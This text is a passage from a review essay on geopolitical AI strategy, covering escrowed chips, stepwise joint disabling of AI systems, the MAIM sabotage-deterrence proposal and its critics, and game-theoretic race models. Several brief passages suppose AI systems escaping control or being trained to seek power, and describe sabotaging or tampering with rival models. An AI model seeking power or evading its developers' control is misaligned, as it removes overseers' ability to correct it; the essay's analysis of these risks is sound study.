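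Their main suggestion for a reducible cost is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the state keeps its promise. Chips suit this purpose because A could keep using them remotely, while the host country could seize or destroy them if A broke its word. Remote use also removes the need for a return date. With a fixed return date, A could wait to get its deposit back and attack the next day.

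The size of the deposit is a harder problem, because a deposit large enough to restrain a dominant state may be larger than any government would agree to. If A were dominant, it might also take its chips back by force, but it would have to attack the host and B at the same time, since the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed the attack.

Foreclosure guarantees would reassure B completely if they worked. But even if A's known AI systems reliably refused prohibited tasks, B would have to be sure that A had no secret systems without these limits. A's permitted research might also produce new weapons, and each AI system would have to pass the limits on to any successor it helped build. Patell and Guest point out that limits no one could remove would themselves be dangerous, because developers may need to correct a system's goals. They also sketch weapons that can fire only in response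 to an attack, and assets that lock themselves if their owner strikes first. They think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such measures today.

They conclude that credible restraint is hard to achieve if rivals are certain that the United States will become dominant and would use its dominance against them. In that case, achieving it might require both a major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. Real rivals would probably be less certain, since they may doubt that AI can bring such dominance, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would want to destroy them.

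Suppose B will fight only if it puts the risk of being dominated above 10 per cent, and it initially gives each of these three conditions a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold. The risk is then 12.5 per cent, and A can remove B's reason to fight by lowering B's estimate of the third condition, that A has hostile intent, from 50 to 40 per cent. If B is certain of the first two conditions, A has to lower that estimate to 10 per cent. If B expects to catch up eventually, A's promise needs to last only until then.

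### Does restraint concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would practise restraint for its own benefit, because a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if it won. They are answering the objection that reassuring adversaries is a concession, and that a state should not make concessions to them. In their view, the United States would give up only the ability to threaten its rivals' survival. They add that during the Cold War it sometimes arranged its nuclear forces for stability instead of for winning a war.

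Pauly (2025), in *Deterrence, Reassurance and the North Korean Nuclear Standoff*, traces such objections to a misleading instinct to associate deterrence with strength and reassurance with comforting the enemy. He considers deterrence and reassurance complementary.

Patell and Guest's reply depends on how likely a preventive war is. They note that Hendrycks and colleagues consider it quite likely, while Burdette and colleagues, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2025, thought AI probably would not cause the next big war. If the risk is small, burdensome guarantees are hard to justify solely as a way to prevent war. But A has another reason to offer them, because it wants B to disable its system.

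A state that can bind itself may face more demands to do so. If A can credibly promise to respect B's sovereignty, B may ask it to promise other things. Patell and Guest leave open how to keep such demands reasonable.

### Disabling together, in steps

*Demonstrating Restraint* is about one state binding itself, and leaves agreements between several states to future research. If two states both disable their systems, neither gains a lead to exploit, but each has to worry that the other will cheat. It helps if they act at the same time. It also helps to divide the work into small matched steps, so that a state loses only a little before it notices the other cheating.

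Suppose that each of two states gains 40 if both disable their AI systems, and 60 if it keeps its own while the other disables. If everything happens in one step, each does better by cheating. If the process is split into ten equal steps, each state gains 4 from every step that both carry out. A state that cheats gains 6 from that step, and the process ends. Cheating at the first step therefore means giving up 40 to gain 6. At the tenth step, a state gives up only 4, so it does better by cheating. If both states expect the tenth step to fail, the ninth is effectively the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to every earlier step.

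A process of small steps therefore needs a safeguard for the last one. If each state leaves a deposit with a third country and loses it by cheating, a deposit worth just over 2 is enough to make the tenth and last step safe, which makes the earlier ones safe too. A single-step process would need a deposit worth just over 20, so dividing the process up makes the required deposit much smaller.

A real sequence would be less even. The one below, also an illustration, assumes that A's system is a few months ahead of B's and that A has imposed sanctions on B. A lifts some of the sanctions after each step, so B doesn't have to wait until the end for its reward.

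| Step | What the states do | Why A might stop | Why B might stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both pause training on the same day | It is using up time in which it could extend its lead | The pause leaves it in second place |
| 2 | Both list their large data centres and admit inspectors | It has learned enough to demand more, or to attack | It fears that A will use the list for targeting |
| 3 | Both shut down a quarter of the listed AI chips each month | Its companies are losing business | It has fewer chips and may run short sooner |
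| 4 | Both put their weights under a seal that neither can open alone | It could keep a hidden copy | It could keep a hidden copy |
| 5 | A lifts its remaining sanctions, and the deposits stay in place | B has already complied | It could restart in secret once the sanctions are gone |

How much a state risks at each step depends on how much it disables and how long it would take to discover that the other had cheated. In the earlier example of dividing 100 a year, a step would be small enough if the cheated state still had at least a 25 per cent chance of winning a confrontation. Equal percentage cuts may be unfair. If B has far fewer chips than A and each shuts down three quarters of its chips, B could be left unable to run an advanced system while A still can.

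The fourth step is the most dangerous because weights, unlike chips, can't be disabled bit by bit. A state that has deleted nine of its ten copies still has the whole model. A state with a hidden copy would have no reason to stop the sequence, so it would carry out every remaining step and wait for the other side to finish. Shutting down the chips first makes a hidden copy less useful, since the state would need to restart a data centre or find other chips to run it. A joint off-switch could make that even harder.

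Small steps also take time, which the two states may not have if one of the systems is getting out of control. They could pause both systems at once, since a pause is easy to reverse, and negotiate the remaining steps afterwards.

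## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Disabling two AI systems in matched steps requires both governments to want a deal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues consider governments that may not want one. They expect such governments to refrain from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage it. They call this deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD).

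The paper makes a prediction and a recommendation. Some critics have confused the two, according to Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ("ASI" is short for artificial superintelligence). The prediction is that states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy. Hendrycks and Schmidt repeat it in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that they expect MAIM to become the default regime. The recommendation is that states should make this standoff more orderly. Hendrycks and colleagues add that they are not advocating attacks.

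### Why a rival would not stand by

Suppose state A believes that state B will soon have a superintelligence and that nobody else will. B could then put the equivalent of a huge staff of superhuman scientists to work on weapons. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry less about any one weapon than about B's ability to develop new ones faster than anyone could respond. B might even find a way around A's nuclear deterrent. A could not rely on B's promise to be peaceful, and even if B kept it, A would be in danger if B lost control of the system. A therefore has a strong motive to stop the project before B finishes it.

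They think the most plausible route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and design their successors. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion could make a lead of months impossible to overcome, because AI research would then run at machine speed.

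The argument depends on how fast AI improves. Delaney notes that if progress is too fast, the threatened state may not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would leave time to respond.

A's leaders would also have to understand what was happening. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they don't need a theory of superintelligence to get ready. But a president who has never taken superintelligence seriously may still refuse to use what the agencies have prepared. Delaney reports that influential people in China appear more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, a breakthrough could surprise them even with excellent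 spies.

### The ladder of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect A to escalate gradually, in roughly this order:

1. Espionage, to find out what B is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which degrades B's training run or equipment without revealing who did it.
3. Overt cyberattacks, which B can see.
4. Physical strikes on data centres, as a last resort against the project itself.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

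Only the last rung of the ladder is punishment rather than denial. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says that escalating gradually gives B chances to back down and lets A find out whether a mild attack is enough before trying a harsher one.

The proposal assumes B could not protect its project, at least for now. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres that are too large and hot to hide underground easily. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most AI companies have remarkably lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. B could fix some of these weaknesses,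 but only by spending time and money it would rather spend on winning the race.

### Measures to keep the standoff stable

If states only prepared to sabotage each other, they would constantly risk misunderstanding. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want both sides to know the escalation ladder in advance, so that B does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. They want large data centres built in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people. They also propose inspections to distinguish destabilizing projects from data centres that only run consumer services, and suggest joint off-switches as a further step.

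Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid fortifying their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, somewhat as the superpowers once limited their missile defences. Delaney goes further and lists weaker cybersecurity among the policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race. Someone who preferred the race would instead harden the data centres and promise severe retaliation. Under the most stable version of MAIM, a government would therefore deliberately leave its most valuable technology project exposed to its main rival.

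Remote data centres have a drawback too. If a strike would kill few people, A's threat to launch one is easier to believe, but A may also be more likely to launch one by mistake.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name invites a comparison with MAD that does not hold up well in detail.

| | Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What B must not do | Launch a nuclear attack | Make a bid for AI dominance |
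| What A threatens | To devastate B | To disable B's project, with wider hostilities in reserve |
| When A acts | After B's attack | Before B's project succeeds |
| What A needs | Weapons that survive B's attack | Knowledge of the project and a way to disable it |
| Where retaliation comes in | A's retaliation is the threat | B may retaliate against A's sabotage |

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney object that retaliation would be less reliable under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) than under mutual assured destruction (MAD), and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor an identifiable attacker, because a state acts when it perceives a threat, not after an attack, and the prospect of sabotage can discourage a rival even if the rival could never prove who was responsible. They also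 set a more modest goal for MAIM than MAD's. It is meant to hold off destabilizing projects for some years until states can move to something more verifiable.

Sabotage can work as denial without being attributed, because a project that keeps failing is a bad investment whoever is causing the failures. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want A to use early sabotage to warn B that it has crossed a line, and that fails if B mistakes the sabotage for a software bug. To send the warning, A would have to either stop hiding its role or tell B privately what it had done.

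B also has less reason to feel safe under MAIM than under MAD, where it can avoid A's retaliation by not attacking. Under MAIM, B's safety depends on what A believes about B's data centres, which B can only partly control.

### Whether A can see the decisive moment

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that A's beliefs would be accurate enough. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress, because new algorithms can matter as much and are far harder to see. His example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It needed much less infrastructure than American frontier models, and senior officials from two US administrations said it had surprised them.

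A would also have to watch many places at once, because at least a dozen laboratories in the United States are developing frontier models, some of them at several sites. Spying could provoke a crisis, because an agent who can tell A how close B is to superintelligence can probably also steal what A needs to get there first. B also has reason to spread false information that makes its project look less advanced than it is.

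A can make two kinds of mistake. It might see B stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service, take this for a rush to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough. The second mistake could be much worse for A, which gives A a reason to attack on weak evidence. Suppose A thinks that domination by B would be ten times as bad as the conflict an attack would start, and that the attack would certainly work. A then does better by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of a breakthrough is above 10 per cent. If its estimates are accurate, about nine in ten attacks launched just above that threshold would hit a harmless project.

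B can make the same calculation. The AI Frontiers article describes a spiral in which each side considers attacking first because it expects the other to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make war more likely, but blame the development of superintelligence for this. They argue that states would have the same fears and incentives without MAIM, and that MAIM at least proposes inspections and a known escalation ladder. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks MAIM created the danger, but Arnold has a different objection. He thinks MAIM could work, but only after states have found better ways to observe each other, and pointing out that every alternative has the same problem doesn't solve it.

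### Where the red line is

Abecassis tests MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The target state must need to cross a red line to do what the deterring state opposes, and the deterring state must be able to monitor that line and communicate it clearly. The deterring state must also have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the target expects to gain, and the target must weigh harm against gain when deciding how to act. He finds that MAIM has problems with most of these conditions, but regards the red line as its major flaw.

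Hendrycks has given a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. The MIRI essay says this is about the latest point at which anyone could react. It also says B is unlikely to cross the line at an identifiable moment. AI systems already speed up human researchers, and will do so increasingly, so B could move towards full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

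Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, raises other problems. A model that B trains to be better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if B didn't intend that. Even developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add to its abilities after training.

Abecassis also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives A the leverage to demand inspections. But if A needs inspections to know whether B has crossed the line, the threat has no credible trigger until A has them. A could instead threaten things that have no clear connection to dangerous AI. Abecassis likens this to blackmail, which B would have reason to resist.

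Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no one has taken down the US power grid. Delaney similarly argues that NATO countries have not told Russia exactly what would make them shoot down one of its jets, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would not respond.

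However, a blackout or a jet in foreign airspace is easy to notice, and the state responsible usually knows what it has done. B's engineers, by contrast, could hand their research over to AI systems one task at a time, with no outward sign and without anyone in B's government deciding to cross a line. Vagueness may still make B cautious, but it is less likely to help A and B agree on whether B has gone too far.

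The two sides are closer on what to do about it. Abecassis would put the red line at advanced chip manufacture or at large concentrations of chips, which are easier to monitor, and accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, long enough to respond. But they say that if it proved too fast, the same inspections could support earlier red lines with wider safety margins. The two sides mainly disagree about how much useful AI to give up before anyone knows how fast a recursion would be.

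### Whether the threat would make B stop

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that B may as well carry on with its project and hope that A's sabotage fails, because B would also lose the project by halting it.

The earlier example, where the system was worth 30 to B, left out the cost of the project, so the threat of sabotage alone worked only if sabotage was certain to succeed. If finishing the project costs 6, B stops when the chance of successful sabotage is above 80 per cent. If protecting the project against sabotage doubles the cost to 12, B stops when that chance is above 60 per cent, but the protection also makes sabotage less likely to succeed.

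Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a rival that refuses to stop, because the rival must divert resources from research to defence. A could also reserve its harshest threats for the riskiest methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and so steer B towards safer ones. They also argue that if B fortified its project and refused all inspections and talks, it would prove its hostile intentions. But a frightened government might do the same things for defensive reasons, so this would be weaker evidence than they suggest. They doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected its rivals to respond in these ways. If they are wrong, the regime can still slow B down, but it will not deter B.

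The RAND commentary also warns that A might attack too early because of poor intelligence, and calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence. But whether B retaliates depends on its own view, and if B thinks its companies are building a commercial product, it will see sabotage as an unprovoked attack on its economy. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that most people do not yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect this to change, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

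Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) may be most dangerous while some of the main decision-makers don't yet believe in it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that MAIM works only if they already do. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task.) A state with an AI project has to know that its rival regards the project as a threat to the rival's survival. If only the rival has absorbed this idea, it may think it has given ample warning while the state with the project thinks it is hearing the usual complaints.

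### How much time sabotage would buy

The MIRI essay argues that sabotage probably would not set B back far enough to matter, since developers monitor training closely and can return to a copy saved before the damage. An attack on the hardware would have to reach chips of different designs in buildings run by different organizations, and the defenders could cut the power before it spread. Abecassis mentions tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both kept advancing, only more slowly. He had not yet encountered an exercise in which even physical strikes stopped AI development, though he says the sample is small.

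If sabotage only delays B's AI project, A will be tempted to threaten more than sabotage. Abecassis thinks the threat of a delay would not deter a state that believed world dominance, or its own survival, was at stake. To deter such a state, A would have to threaten B's economy or armed forces. MAIM would then deter by punishment instead of denial, which is more likely to escalate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect deterrence to slow AI development but not stop it permanently, because algorithms and chips would keep improving until a state could build a more advanced system without a giant data centre. They note that cyberattacks have seldom done severe and well-targeted damage, even in wars involving leading cyber powers.

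But a delay can still be useful, especially to a state that is only months behind. Delaney adds that A could tamper with B's models, or claim to have done so. B might then finish its system on schedule but not dare to use it for military purposes.

A would probably have to repeat the sabotage, however. Barnett and Scher ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, since each side would strengthen its defences and the other might eventually run out of ways to sabotage it.

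### What remains if B hardens its project

B might get much better at defending its AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect state-backed projects to have far higher security than today's companies, and suggest that B could use its own AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks no longer worked, A could threaten only missile strikes, so a dispute could begin with an attack on B's territory rather than a spoiled training run.

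A mistake in that position would be dangerous. If B had started hiding its work, for example, A might misidentify the data centre where B was training its most advanced system and fire on the wrong building. Delaney points out that China faces a further problem, because the United States apparently couldn't know that a conventional strike by China's long-range missiles was non-nuclear. Weaker states might reach this position sooner, since some could lack the means for effective cyberattacks from the start.

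Hendrycks and Khoja do not mention this paper, but parts of their essay bear on it. Hardening would take B a long time and slow B down, and A would see it happening. They propose that states refrain from hardening.

B seems unlikely to hold off improving its security for long. Barnett and Scher note that MAIM needs security good enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing the model weights, yet poor enough for a rival state to watch the project and sabotage it. B can't easily fix a flaw that thieves could exploit while leaving it open for A. Inspections could replace some of A's spying, which would let B improve its security while A could still monitor the project, but A would still need some way to stop it.

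Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence on these grounds. They think a race to AGI would also increase the risk of nuclear war, and they can't determine which risk is greater.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has put probabilities on the prediction that states will behave as MAIM says. He considers the case in which the United States leads and China does the sabotaging, and divides it into three claims:

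1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent likely).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. If both are true, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

He doubts the first claim mainly because even a superintelligence might not be able to overcome China's nuclear deterrent. China's leaders may also find such speculative dangers hard to take seriously. The second claim could be wrong if China fears American retaliation or expects to catch up by copying American advances. He supports the third claim by arguing that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China would probably accept limits on its own AI in return. But hawks in Washington might see any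 concession as weakness, or think that China was bluffing.

Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. The same figures give the chances of the other outcomes.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to be disempowered | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
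| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

In the third row, one nuclear power has seriously damaged another's leading technology, but the other refuses to back down. By Delaney's figures, this outcome is about two thirds as likely as success.

The result is sensitive to small changes in the three figures. If each is ten percentage points lower, the chance of success falls to 15 per cent (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5), and if each is ten points higher, it rises to 39 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7).

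The second figure also depends partly on the third because, as Delaney notes, China may be less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. If a US vow to retaliate lowered the chance that the United States would back down from 60 to 40 per cent, and nothing else changed, the chance of success would fall to 17 per cent. But the vow might also deter China. If it lowered the second figure from 60 to, say, 45 per cent, the chance of success would fall to about 13 per cent. The chance of a damaging Chinese attack would drop from 42 to 32 per cent, but the chance of an attack that the United States resists would rise from 17 to 19 per cent.

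Delaney's definitions also create two problems. He describes the 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but the second claim already includes a delay of that length, so his figures imply a 42 per cent chance of such a delay. The second claim also covers only delays caused by attacks. If the United States never raced because it expected sabotage, China would have nothing to attack, the claim would be false, and the table would count a complete success for deterrence as a failure. Delaney recognizes that the United States might choose not to race for this reason, but his multiplication leaves out that possibility.

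These are one researcher's judgements about events without precedent, so they can't be checked against past cases and give little reason to prefer 25 per cent to 15 or 40. They are more useful for locating disagreements, since a critic can accept the figure for China's fears and dispute the one for American restraint. They also make it hard to treat MAIM as the default, as Hendrycks and Schmidt do, without being much more confident than Delaney about all three claims.

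### Joint disabling or mutual delay

If the threat works, B holds back from a bid for dominance, but neither state has to switch off the AI systems it already runs, seal their weights or shut down any chips. Without further agreement, MAIM delays both states, though each keeps improving its AI up to the point where it thinks the other would attack.

Mutual delay can still help. Suppose state B is eight months ahead of state A, and each side's sabotage halves the other's speed. A now needs sixteen months to reach B's current position, so B's lead has doubled in calendar time. But B's next breakthrough also takes twice as long, so A has more time to respond.

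Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will lead to something better. They think wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt only if they could detect and stop violations, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to set up the necessary inspections. In the later stages that Barnett and Scher describe, states could give each other more access for monitoring and dismantle data centres or chip factories so that a breakout would take longer. With enough of both, the regime would resemble a joint off-switch. If AI systems able to automate research already existed, states might have to delete them and go back to weaker ones, which Barnett and Scher think would be difficult to verify.

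This progression is not guaranteed. To maintain its threat, each state needs secret ways into the other's projects, and inspections might expose them. Hendrycks and colleagues ultimately want a slow intelligence recursion under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits, rather than joint disabling.

Mutual delay also protects less against loss of control of AI than against dominance by one state. Barnett and Scher warn that two states that no longer feared each other might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, and lose control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a danger in the standoff itself, because states may train their AI systems to outmanoeuvre a powerful enemy, which would encourage the systems to seek power. But a delay also gives researchers more time to learn how to make AI safe, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum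 can't say which effect would be larger.

Two of the three RAND commentators have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also emphasize resilience, and want to discourage conflict without disrupting American AI progress. If a state were confident of surviving its rival's breakthrough, it would have less reason to attack the rival's data centres or to press the rival to disable anything. But that confidence would not shut down a system that had escaped the rival's control.

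## What formal models predict

A formal model starts a step earlier than Delaney's estimate, with a list of each government's choices and a payoff for every outcome. The modeler then looks for an equilibrium, an outcome where neither government could do better by changing only its own choice. A model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions accurately describe the US or Chinese government.

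Four recent models of an AI race between two states differ on whether the states would hold back. Much of the difference comes from what each model assumes about a state that waits.

### A race in which danger does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states competing to deploy AGI. Each can deploy first or let the other do so. Deploying costs I. With probability p the system is safe, and deploying it brings a prize worth V. If it is unsafe, it causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D. (These letters had different meanings in the earlier examples.) In the starkest version, the state that comes second gets none of the prize.

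Tan contrasts this with a nuclear first strike, where p is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before it can retaliate. A state that holds its fire gets 0, because peace continues. Striking therefore pays only if the prize is above

V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p.

With I = 10 and D = 1,000, the threshold is about 122 if p is 0.9 and 9,100 if p is 0.1. A more destructive war raises the threshold, so the danger of war acts as a deterrent.

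In the AI race, if a state waits, its rival deploys instead, and a catastrophe would hit both of them. Waiting is therefore worth −(1 − p)D, not 0. Deploying carries the same expected loss, so the loss cancels out and the threshold falls to I/p. This is about 11 if p is 0.9 and 100 if p is 0.1, however large D is.

If p is 0.9 and the prize is worth 50, deploying first gives a state an average of 45 − 100 − 10 = −65, while waiting gives it −100. The state therefore deploys, although both states would get 0 if neither deployed. Tan calls the range of prize values in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region." With the other numbers unchanged, this range runs from 11 to 122, and a larger D widens it by raising the upper end.

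Evidence of danger therefore does not slow the race in Tan's model, whereas in the earlier inequality it made B more willing to disable its system. It can even speed up the race if each state thinks its own system is safer. If B believes that its system is safe with probability 0.9 and A's with probability 0.85, deploying first spares B an expected loss of 50. That exceeds the deployment cost of 10, so B would race even if the prize were worth nothing. For this reason, Tan expects a limited AI disaster to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs.

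The result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, whereas coercion is an attempt to make it a choice that can be deterred.

### What changes if rivals can punish racing

An expected penalty of K that falls only on the state that deploys stays in the comparison and raises the threshold to (I + K)/p. With p at 0.9, an expected penalty of 100 restores the nuclear threshold of 122.

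Tan derives this result for a deposit that a state loses if it deploys a system without a safety certificate. The liability would have to be 2D for the state to take full account of the harm to both sides. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much when D is the harm from global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold. The state has to pay the deposit before deploying, because nobody could collect it after a catastrophe.

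Sabotage, the threat behind MAIM, differs in that it gives the waiting state a chance to stop the catastrophe. Suppose, extending Tan's model, that a state that waits can stop its rival's deployment half the time, and that this ends the race. Its expected loss from waiting then falls from 100 to 50, and the threshold rises to 67. The danger deters again, but only half as strongly as in the nuclear case.

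That assumes only the waiting state can sabotage. If each state can stop the other's project half the time, deploying is also half as likely to cause a catastrophe, so D drops out again and the threshold is only 22. It is higher than 11 because a sabotaged project wastes the money spent on it. Barnett and Scher think a sabotage regime could be stable only if both sides have enough visibility and capability. In this extension, equal capability halves the risk of catastrophe but does not make either state more afraid of causing one.

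| Situation (I = 10, D = 1,000, p = 0.9) | Threshold | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear first strike | (I + (1 − p)D)/p | 122 |
| AI race | I/p | 11 |
| Expected penalty of 100 for deploying | (I + 100)/p | 122 |
| The waiting state stops its rival half the time | (I + 0.5(1 − p)D)/p | 67 |
| Each state stops the other half the time | I/(0.5p) | 22 |
| The second state gets 40 per cent of the prize | I/(0.2p) | 56 |

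The last row shows Tan's other remedy, a treaty under which the winner shares the proceeds. If the second state gets half, neither state has a reason to hurry. But the treaty has the same commitment problem, because the winner would have to keep its promise after becoming dominant.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

Tan's numbers look more encouraging if both states can choose to wait. This example again uses a prize of 50 and assumes that if both race, each is equally likely to come first.

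| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Race | −65 | −82.5 |

A state now does better by doing whatever it expects its rival to do, whether that is waiting or racing. This is a trust dilemma, in which mutual waiting and mutual racing are both equilibria but both states prefer mutual waiting.

If the prize is worth 200, racing against a rival that waits is worth 70, and racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Yet if both race, each gets −15 on average, so both would be better off if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which the 2026 forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* defines as a game in which defecting is the dominant strategy even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. A promise to wait is useless here unless something enforces it, whereas in a trust dilemma each state only has to convince the other that it will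 wait.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their model, the United States and a rival such as China each choose whether to cooperate by not developing superintelligence or defect by racing to build it. Each gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table matches their explanation only if the second player's payoff is listed first in each cell.) If racing alone yielded 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, so their argument depends on their reasons for giving such a low value to winning a race against a restrained rival.

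They begin with the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and governments know it. They then identify three dangers that even a winner would face:

- Rivals may attack before the project succeeds, for the reasons behind MAIM. The leader could avoid this if its rivals were unaware of the danger, did not know how far it had got, or thought they could win. But the first removes the reason to race, the second is unlikely for such a large project, and the third requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.
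- An advantage is likely to be decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, and this is also when developers would find it hardest to keep control.
- The few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power at home, so a democracy could win the race and cease to be one.

How much trust the states need depends on the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine (about 11 per cent) chance that its rival will hold back too. They say their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint, and the game would still be a trust dilemma. But if mutual restraint were worth 2.1 instead of 10, a state would have to be about 91 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

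In these models, even a state that puts survival first can still decide to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. It then builds the system. If an agreement convinced it that the chance of China building one was below 10 per cent, it would decide not to build, provided it did not also value winning for its own sake.

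The trust dilemma also requires governments to recognize the dangers of winning. If B's leaders are confident that they could control a superintelligence and survive the crisis, they may put the payoff from winning at 12 rather than Katzke and Futerman's 2. B would then race even if it trusted A completely.

Timing may explain part of the difference between these results. In Tan's model, states are already racing. Tan cites a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose before the race begins, and cooperation becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also finds that adding existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

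### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be before two states, a leader and a laggard, preferred to stop racing. Each state can race, with a 15 per cent risk that its system causes a catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system completely safe. If there is no catastrophe, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe harms both states by C.

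The size of the gap determines each state's chance of winning, and a state that races against a paused rival improves its odds. Let L be the chance that a state loses when both make the same choice, s the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and σ the degree of technological uncertainty, and let B = (1 − s)/σ. A state then pauses alongside a paused rival if

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))L/(1 − s) − 1,

and pauses even against a racing rival if

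C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)L/(1 − s) − 1.

The formulas are the same for both states, but the laggard has a larger L, so its thresholds are higher. For one of the cases that Roussel and colleagues plot, in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and uncertainty is low (σ = 0.1), they give these values of C:

| Leader's chance of winning if both do the same | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses even if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses even if leader races |
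|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no gap) | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 88% | Always | 1.4 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

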